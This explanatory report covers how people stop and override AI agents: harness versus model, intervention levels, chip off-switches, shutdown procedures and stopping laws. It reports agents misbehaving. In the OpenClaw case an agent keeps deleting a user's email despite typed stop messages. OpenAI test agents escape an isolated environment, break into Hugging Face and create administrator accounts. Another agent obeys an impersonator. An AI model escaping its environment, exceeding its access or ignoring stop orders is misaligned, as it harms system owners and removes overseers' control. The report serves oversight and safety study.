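# Shutting Down and Overriding AI Systems: How Human Stop Mechanisms Work and How Far They Depend on Attention

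## What does it take for a person to stop an AI system?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. People who use an agent usually keep some power over it while it runs. They may have a kill switch, meaning any way to halt a running system quickly, or require the agent to wait for approval before certain kinds of action. They may also reserve an override, a human decision that replaces or reverses one made by the system without necessarily stopping it. Most of these controls work only if a person notices the trouble, judges it correctly and acts in time. Rules about stopping machines are much older than computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) dates one of them to 1893, when the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

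### The escalator at Davis station

Perez takes the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case. People should stop an escalator more reliably than other machines, because anyone nearby can see the hazard and recognise it without expertise, nobody needs permission to press the button, and pressing it is generally safe.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis, a Boston-area transit station. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them. A transit employee pressed the button at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

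The button worked once somebody pressed it, and crews who inspected the escalator afterwards reported no mechanical problems, according to Hoodline's *MBTA Chief Reacts After Davis Square Escalator Death* (2026). Two riders had briefly pulled at McCluskey and moved on. After roughly eighteen minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), a passer-by called the emergency number, and the escalator kept running until staff arrived. At least three people noticed that something was wrong and tried to help, but none of them pressed the button.

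The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to push the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator caught a second rider, and Perez reports that someone used the stop within about two minutes. The campaign may well have helped, but the two accidents also differed in other ways. In July the person who pressed the button was directly ahead of the one who fell, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) describes, whereas many of the riders in February were walking past on a parallel staircase. The death had also been in the news for months. Passers-by had pressed the stop in another local entrapment in June, which ended without injury according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). Three accidents are too few to separate these explanations. They do show that whether the same kind of button on the same transit network saves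 someone depends on who is nearby and whether they think to press it.

### Model and harness

It is obvious what an escalator's stop button has to stop, but less obvious for an AI agent, because an agent consists of two quite different things.

The model is the trained network, which takes in and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the model, carries out the actions it requests, and holds its passwords and permissions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula, agent = model + harness, and warns that usage varies. Some developers use "harness" only for the program that drives the model, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from. The broad sense, in which the harness is everything except the model, is more useful for thinking about stopping.

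A model by itself can't delete a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The process is a loop:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's message, together with a list of the tools available.
2. The model replies with a structured request, which names a tool and supplies the details (which file to write, say, or which record to update).
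3. The program performs the operation and sends the result back to the model.
4. The model replies again, and the program repeats the cycle until a reply arrives that asks for no further tool, or until something else ends the exchange.

For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run this loop, and the developer's program usually receives information about a step only after it has happened. The harness can therefore run on machines belonging to more than one company, which affects where a person can stop the system.

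Perez concludes that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the account sends it. Text in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise has no effect until a program acts on it. A person can therefore halt the program by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This is reassuring, but it assumes that the agent can't use its own tools to alter the harness, and whether an agent would have any reason to try is a separate question.

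In the same month as the Davis accident, another stop command went to the wrong half. Summer Yue, a director at Meta AI, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails. A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, told the agent at 6:01 not to do that, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the deletions continued between her messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. The agent halted only when she "killed all the processes on the host," as she put it in a quote in IBTimes UK's *Meta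 AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Yue did more than the riders at Davis. She noticed within minutes, judged correctly, and tried repeatedly to intervene. It's unclear from her account exactly why the typed messages had no effect. But a typed "stop" is one more piece of text in the model's input, while ending the processes shuts down the program that was doing the deleting.

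### What each arrangement asks of a person

Yue tried two kinds of control when she said "don't act until I tell you" and when she ran to the computer, and they make different demands. A good way to compare such controls is to ask what happens if the person responsible does nothing.

An AI system with a kill switch keeps running unless someone notices a problem and acts on it. Noticing is difficult partly because there is usually nothing to stop, and people watching for a rare event get worse at spotting it over time.

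A confirmation requirement is a rule that the system must wait for a person's approval before taking a given kind of action. It puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part before the action takes effect. Some writers use the phrase more loosely. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price count a person as in the loop if she is able to intervene in an individual decision, even if she does not. Under a confirmation requirement, ignoring a request is harmless because the system just waits. The danger is that the person will approve a request carelessly. She has to scrutinise each one, and an agent that works through hundreds of steps can generate a great many, nearly all innocent.

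An expiring permission is authority to run or act that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. If everyone forgets about the system, it stops and leaves some work unfinished, whereas neglecting a kill switch might mean losing an inbox. But an expiring permission can't ensure that anyone thinks carefully before renewing it. Something like this already exists on a small scale in Anthropic's servers, where the loop for web search and similar tools pauses after a fixed number of rounds and resumes only if the customer's program sends the conversation back. A developer can write that program to send it back every time, so that no one has to attend to the pause.

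An override can accompany any of these. To use one, a person has to notice that a decision looks wrong, much as with a kill switch, and also know what the right decision would have been.

### The chain from noticing to halting

For a kill switch to succeed, five things must happen in order: someone notices the problem, that person decides to stop the system, they act in time, the mechanism works, and the system halts. The mechanism can work without halting the system. For example, revoking a password may go as planned while a second copy of the agent keeps running with another password.

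The chance of a successful stop is the product of five conditional probabilities, each one taken on the assumption that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(stop) = P(notices) × P(decides, given noticing) × P(in time, given both) × P(mechanism works, given all three) × P(system halts, given all four)

Here is an example with invented numbers. They are illustrative and describe no real system.

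| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Decides to stop | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Acts in time | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Mechanism works | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| System halts | 0.99 | 0.61 |

None of these figures looks alarming alone, but together they mean that the stop fails about four times in ten. Most of these failures happen before anybody touches the mechanism. If engineers made the switch perfect, so that the last two figures became 1, the overall chance of a successful stop would rise only from 0.61 to 0.65, while raising the chance of deciding from 0.80 to 0.95 would take it to 0.72. With different numbers the balance would change, and a badly built switch can easily be the weakest part. But a test of the switch alone doesn't measure the failures that happen before anyone uses it.

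The invented 0.8 for deciding may also be too high. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") when the approach is unstable. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project, which Perez cites, found that trained pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The figure doesn't carry over directly to AI agents, since crews who continued may have judged that they could still land safely. But it does show that people can often fail to use an available stop, even when a clear rule requires it, if carrying on seems likely to be fine.

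Adding more people raises the chance of a stop by less than it would if they acted independently. If each of the dozen or so people who walked past McCluskey had had an independent one-in-five chance of pressing the button, the probability that none of them would press it would have been about 7% (0.8^12). But bystanders influence one another. Psychologists quoted by Hoodline point to the bystander effect, in which people are unsure whether they are looking at an emergency and suppose that someone else will deal with it. Each person who walks on makes it look less like an emergency to the next. The morning in Davis may have been unusually bad, since a study of street-camera footage in several countries, which Perez also cites, found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Still, an organisation that gives five people access to a kill switch should not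 assume that it has five independent chances of a stop.

### Safe states and fail-safe design

Stopping a system when no stop is needed can do harm. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can injure riders, so operators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. Washington's transit authority for a time left its emergency buttons unpublicised, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The more harm a stop can do, the longer a sensible person will hesitate and the less likely they are to go through with it.

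Engineers deal with this by designing for a safe state, a condition in which a halted system, and whatever depended on it, does no further harm. For an escalator, standing still is close enough to a safe state. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power abruptly can set off the runaway reaction that the operator wanted to prevent. Trained staff and automatic equipment therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state," but, as Perez points out, the law does not define that state. For an AI agent, it will often depend on the job. An agent can halt harmlessly after suggesting deletions, but if it halts partway through moving a company's records, some of them may be in neither the old location nor the new one.

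A fail-safe system is designed so that a breakdown or loss of signal puts it in a safe state, without anyone having to notice the fault. On a lorry with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a serious leak puts them on. Process plants commonly work on the same principle, and a loss of power drives them towards shutdown. Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, can't work this way because stopping would be a disaster. Fail-safe design also guards against accidents better than against sabotage. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, written to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to its safe state.

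By this standard, Yue's setup failed in the dangerous direction. Her confirmation requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and when that sentence disappeared, nothing stopped the agent from deleting her email. If the harness had blocked any deletion that lacked a recorded approval, her email would have stayed in place even after the sentence was lost, whether or not she was looking at her phone.

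## Where can an AI system be switched off, and what does each switch leave running?

Yue halted her agent by ending the program on her own computer. Her email provider could also have stopped the deletions by cutting off the agent's access to the inbox, and a company serving the model could have done so by refusing the agent's requests. Each of these stops leaves something different running.

*AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), a policy analysis by Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the places where an AI system can be switched off intervention levels. Each level has one or more owners, who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may be neither the system's developer nor the company using it. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad, and broader stops tend to do more collateral damage. For example,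 a network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many, and data-centre staff can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

From the hardware inwards, the levels compare roughly as follows.

| Level | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it disrupts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and chips | Data-centre staff; for licensed chips, also the licence issuer | At once if unplugged; otherwise when the licence runs out | Any other work on those chips | Copies on other chips |
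| Data centre | The building's operator or a cloud provider | At once, if backup power goes too | Every customer in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Network | The network operator at either end | Seconds, once someone knows what to block | Others sharing the connection | Work that needs no connection |
| Model access | The company serving the model | From the next request | Every user, if the company withdraws the model | Copies of the model that others hold |
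| Accounts and credentials | The service that issued them, or the account holder | From the next action the service refuses | Other programs using the same login | Logins nobody knew the agent had |
| Harness | Whoever runs the machine | At once | Half-finished work | Helper agents and scheduled jobs elsewhere |
| The agent's task | Anyone who can put text in front of the agent | When the agent next reads | Harmless agents that read the same text | Agents that read the text and carry on |

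### Power, buildings and chips

A company can easily stop a model that runs on servers it controls. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026). Vermeer thinks local cutoffs could have dealt with the incidents so far, but he calls a global cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug.

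Data centres have backup power, so switching one off means cutting at least two power supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre also cuts off any important non-AI computing inside it, and therefore recommends keeping that computing separate from AI. Staff can instead unplug only the AI chips. Outsiders can check either kind of shutdown with fairly simple tools, such as cameras, inspections or measurements of power draw, which is an advantage over stops made in software.

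A cloud provider can do much the same from a distance by suspending a customer's account or reducing its supply of chips. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as deployable today. But neither measure affects machines on a company's own premises, and a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

All of these stops need a cooperative person near the machine or in charge of the account, and there may be no such person for stolen or smuggled chips. Sending the chips an "off" signal isn't reliable either, since they might be in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore reverses the default, so that the chip works only while it keeps receiving permission. This is a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator stops signaling.

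Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block works independently:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a large random number and sends it to a licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign that number and returns the result as a licence.
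4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance. The number is new each time, so an old licence won't work again.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block shuts off the part of the chip that it controls.

Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. Anyone trying to use the chip without a licence would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. At about 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

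The harder choice is how long a licence should last. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users before anyone can restore the connection. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips might need a message every minute. That would stop chips very quickly, but a brief network fault could halt all of them at once. If an authority changed its mind just after issuing a one-day licence, a busy chip would keep running for about a day. An idle chip could hold its allowance for longer, because the block counts operations rather than hours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a chip with an expired licence might only slow down.

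The scheme also depends on keeping the signing keys safe. Anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, and a thief could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign together. Whoever issues the licences would still have power over everyone who bought the chips. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed the general idea of AI kill switches before Petrie published this design. For now the argument is about future hardware. Ansari describes built-in off-switches as largely theoretical, and new chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones.

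### Networks, models and accounts

Cutting an agent's network connection isolates it but may not stop it. If the model and harness run on the same machine, the agent can keep changing files there. If the model runs on a company's servers, the harness can no longer reach it and the agent's loop stops.

The company can also break the loop by refusing requests, either from one customer or from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew two models from all users. But a company can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for others to download. Refusing requests also leaves the harness in place, with its passwords and scheduled jobs, and a developer may have set up the harness to switch to another supplier's model when requests to the usual one fail.

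Revoking an agent's credentials stops particular actions, whichever model or harness is behind them. An email provider can protect an inbox by refusing the agent's login, even if it knows nothing about the agent. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product that combines revocation with a halt. According to Axios, an operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Doing both is sensible because any other copy of the agent could use a login that still works. It also makes sense to give every agent its own login, because if five programs share one, staff have to break four of them to stop the fifth, and they may hesitate.

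### Telling an agent to stop

Someone who controls none of these levels may still control what the agent reads. For example, a website's owner can put a message on a page telling any visiting agent to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often this works.

They gave web-browsing agents 550 prompts asking for harmful work in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for security flaws. They tested four agent configurations with several underlying models. They placed the stop message on the second page each agent opened, so every agent that hadn't already refused the task would see it. On a real website, some agents would never reach the message, so the rates below are upper limits.

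The main score is the percentage of runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the message, excluding runs it had already refused. An agent that refuses 20 of 100 tasks at the start and stops at the message in 40 others scores 40 out of 80, or 50%. Lee and colleagues also ran 250 harmless tasks, on GPT-5.2 only, to see whether the same messages would stop agents doing legitimate work.

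| Message on the page | Harmful runs halted (mean) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Text found by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Characters optimised against a different model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best combination of message, model and configuration halted 98% of runs, but the average for each model ranged from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma 4, and a website's owner usually can't tell which model is visiting. The messages also distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless agents. Even the one that did so best reduced the number of tasks legitimate agents completed by nearly three quarters. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and present the messages as a baseline for later research, not as something to deploy. They measured whether an agent halted, but not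 whether it had already done harm.

An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who can get text to the agent can use a text-based stop, so it's a poor substitute for control of the harness or the accounts.

### Immediate and controlled stops

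Operators shut a chemical plant down in a fixed order partly because cutting all the power could stop the pumps that carry heat away from a reaction. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1, which Perez cites, distinguishes a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a category 0 stop is ending its processes immediately, even mid-action. The equivalent of category 1 is for the harness to start nothing new, finish or reverse the current action, and then end the processes. A controlled stop leaves less to clean up, but a misbehaving agent can do more damage while it is being carried out. Yue was right to choose an immediate stop, because saving the rest of her email mattered more than completing or reversing a deletion. For an agent that is moving money between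 accounts, a controlled stop may well be better.

A time limit gets most of the benefit of both a gradual stop and an immediate one. The harness has, for example, a minute to wind down, and then it ends everything whether or not it has finished. The harness needs to do this rather than the model, because a model may or may not act on a request to wind itself down, as with any other message.

### Shutting down one agent in order

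Even after its processes have ended, an agent leaves behind jobs it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

Take an invented agent that pays a company's suppliers. It has started three helper agents to read invoices, match them to orders and enter payments. A scheduled job launches it afresh at 2 a.m. every night. It holds logins for the bank, the accounting system and an email account. It is partway through a batch of 40 payments when an accountant notices that some of the money is going to the wrong place. The bank has completed 25 payments, 3 have gone out without a reply, and 12 are waiting. A reasonable order would be:

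1. Have the bank refuse new payments from the agent's login. This comes first because every further payment could add to the loss, and the bank can do it whatever state the agent is in.
2. Switch off the scheduled job, along with any program that restarts the agent after a crash. Otherwise the agent could be back within seconds, or at 2 a.m.
3. Block the main agent from starting more helpers, then wind down all four agents through the harness. Staff should work from the harness's record of what it has started, and not from the agent's own account. After a minute, the harness ends any process that remains.
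4. Copy the logs before anyone wipes or rebuilds a machine.
5. Revoke all the logins, including any that the helpers received. Changing a password doesn't always end a session that is already open, so staff have to close those separately. They do the remaining work from their own accounts.
6. Settle the payments. Staff ask the bank to recall whichever of the 25 were wrong. They look up the 3 unanswered ones in the bank's records before doing anything else, because resending a payment that had gone through would pay the supplier twice. They delete the 12 that are waiting, so that nothing goes out when the account reopens, and correct any misleading emails the agent has sent.
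7. Verify the stop from outside the agent. Staff check that no agent process remains on any machine, that all three services refuse the old logins, and that the bank has received no new payment requests. Someone looks again after 2 a.m.

If the bank's log shows a refused login after step 5, the money is safe but the shutdown has failed, because something must still be running to attempt the login.

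The order of the steps depends on the harm. If an agent were leaking confidential files, staff would probably cut the network first and deal with unfinished work later. Yue's remedy of ending the processes corresponds to part of step 3.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Ji and colleagues list questions that anyone ordering a shutdown may need to answer, including where the incident is coming from and who owns the mechanism that could halt it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to act without knowing either.

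OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the break-in was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

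Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but states that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company could protect itself without knowing this because it owned the machines and the credentials, but it could not halt the agents, which were running on somebody else's computers.

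The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The investigation that led back to OpenAI's agents did not begin until 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and reported them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, so the companies had good reason to think they were investigating the same incident.

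OpenAI then had to stop the models' activity at several levels. It reports that responders halted the active tests and, in the first hours of 20 July, shut down six workloads that the models had created, disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used to pass messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made. Later that day they blocked the test from running and cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. Six days later, on 29 July, they found that the list of what was running had been incomplete and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

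Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required. On 5 July, after an outage, staff took the compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. This stopped the service but didn't end the testing. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

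According to Axios, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule might not have stopped the run in June, because the responders knew by then what was causing the activity and might have counted a test that was behaving strangely as a false alarm.

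## Who may order a stop, and what does the law require?

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test in June, but decided they didn't need to. A working switch is no use if the people who can reach it don't know what would justify using it, or think someone else has to make the decision.

American refineries have faced a similar problem. Under federal law, a worker may refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, but he has no power to shut down the plant. California gave refinery workers more authority after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. As Perez describes, refinery employers there must let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. This part of the rule settled who could use the shutdown equipment that refineries already had.

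When an AI agent goes wrong, the person who notices, the company that can stop it and the authority entitled to order a stop may be three different parties. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is home, and the child has no account or stop button.

### Four questions

Perez asks four questions of any stop mechanism: what is it possible to stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts? Evidence and knowledge need separate answers. A law might allow a halt whenever there is an imminent danger to life, yet leave open whether a user's report can establish the danger or only the developer's own tests. The answers for three kinds of system look roughly like this:

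| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it possible to stop? | The steps, at once | The process, in a fixed order | Parts of the system, at several places |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Several companies, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A hazard anyone can see | Limits that engineers set in advance | Mostly the company's own judgement |
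| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | Experts' and officials' | Divided among developer, user and the organisation using the system |

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Programs called classifiers screened requests and diverted those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those who worked for the company.

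The order covered only foreigners. Anthropic could close accounts, but it couldn't sort its users by nationality. A user's location doesn't show their nationality, since a French citizen may be working in Chicago and an American in Paris. To be sure of excluding every foreigner, Anthropic had to exclude everyone, and it did.

It was less clear who had the authority to order this. Perez notes that the department has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. The department issued it as an export control, and no American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. An executive order signed a week earlier recognised the risks of such models but did not name anyone who could stop one.

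The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts." The underlying dispute was about whose knowledge should prevail. Anthropic knew the model best but also sold it, and the government hadn't published its reasons.

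Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Without the government's evidence, it's impossible to judge whether the stop was justified. But the episode shows that a government without a kill-switch law can halt a model within days of its release, if the company is within its jurisdiction and complies.

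Users in other countries had no say. A paper from the University of Surrey calls this risk a "foreign kill switch." It recommends that countries deploy advanced AI locally and negotiate access guarantees with other governments, instead of relying on commercial contracts.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out what happens in less prominent cases. The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The questions covered whether the AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved differences between the two sets of codes under a procedure fixed beforehand.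 The AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the case as having no stop.

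Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents. Companies or other private bodies halted it in 76, agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing stop in 340 but didn't. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible but absent, and the coding recorded what was missing. It was legal or institutional authority in 506 and technology in 126, so Perez concludes that for most harms stopping AI is mainly a legal and institutional problem. For autonomous systems the result reverses:

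| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic, such as a risk-scoring tool | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts autonomously over several steps | 5 | 30 |

Even the bottom row includes few agents like Yue's. Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and 6 were software agents. The overall finding about missing authority comes mostly from problems such as deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring.

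The 80% figure isn't a failure rate for kill switches either, because the database collects things that went wrong and became public. Cases where someone quietly stopped an agent in time will seldom appear in it. The coding was also unreliable in places. Across the retained incidents, the two models agreed 80% of the time on what stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez then rechecked 24 of the harder and higher-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

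One coding rule shifts the result towards legal causes. Harms from AI-generated content spread on platforms were coded as cases lacking a legal duty, although no technology can reliably screen such content beforehand. Perez acknowledges that a reader who gives more weight to this technical limit would classify many of these cases as technical.

### Forty instruments, seven binding requirements

Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Chinese measures and two Korean acts.

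The proportion depends partly on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one entry would make the proportion seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws about particular activities, some of which contain stopping powers. Texas's transport code, for instance, lets the state suspend the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle.

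But only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the same system keeps running for everyone else.

Korea comes closer to an emergency stop. The head of any central government agency can require a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient of the order must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no dedicated body exists to use it. In Vietnam, developers and providers must act on a serious incident, and the responsible agencies can require a temporary suspension.

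None of the forty applies to the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on, and none specifies who may authorise a restart. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's own frameworks provide for delaying or withholding development or deployment, but not for halting a model that is already running.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act splits the job of stopping a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it against the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

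Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. The supplier must provide a way to halt it, and the bank must stop using it once the bank has reason to suspect a danger. But the bank monitors the system using instructions the supplier wrote, and it can't inspect the model. Perez calls this kind of trigger "self-judging" because the regulated company decides whether its own duty has arisen. A bank that isn't paying attention may never find a reason to stop using the system.

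National regulators can order a dangerous system off the market or out of use, but the procedure can take days or weeks, and no public authority can shut down a system directly. "High-risk" covers only certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an assistant that tidies a personal inbox would probably fall outside both articles.

Under the Act, both articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, neither article applies yet.

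Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the American order of June, though its legal basis, unlike that of the order, is public.

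### Proposals in the United States

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would create the authority that was missing in June. Developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate measure, and the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. Perez objects that the bill doesn't cover servers, chips or power supplies, and doesn't specify the order in which to apply its measures.

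The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, and in October Perez still listed it among proposals that hadn't become law. In their November analysis of kill switches, Feldgoise and colleagues also mention a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean. Each of the three bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Such an order can direct state agencies, but a general duty on private developers would normally need a statute. In 2024, Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown."

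Supporters of such laws can point to June, when an official stopped a widely used product under an unpublished order. A statute would at least have set in advance who could order a stop and what evidence they needed. Companies also have a financial reason to keep their systems running, so leaving the decision entirely to them is risky.

Opponents can also point to what happened in June, because it shows how readily a government might use such a power without disclosing its evidence. A mistaken stop could also do serious harm if hospitals or utilities depended on the model. S.B. 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

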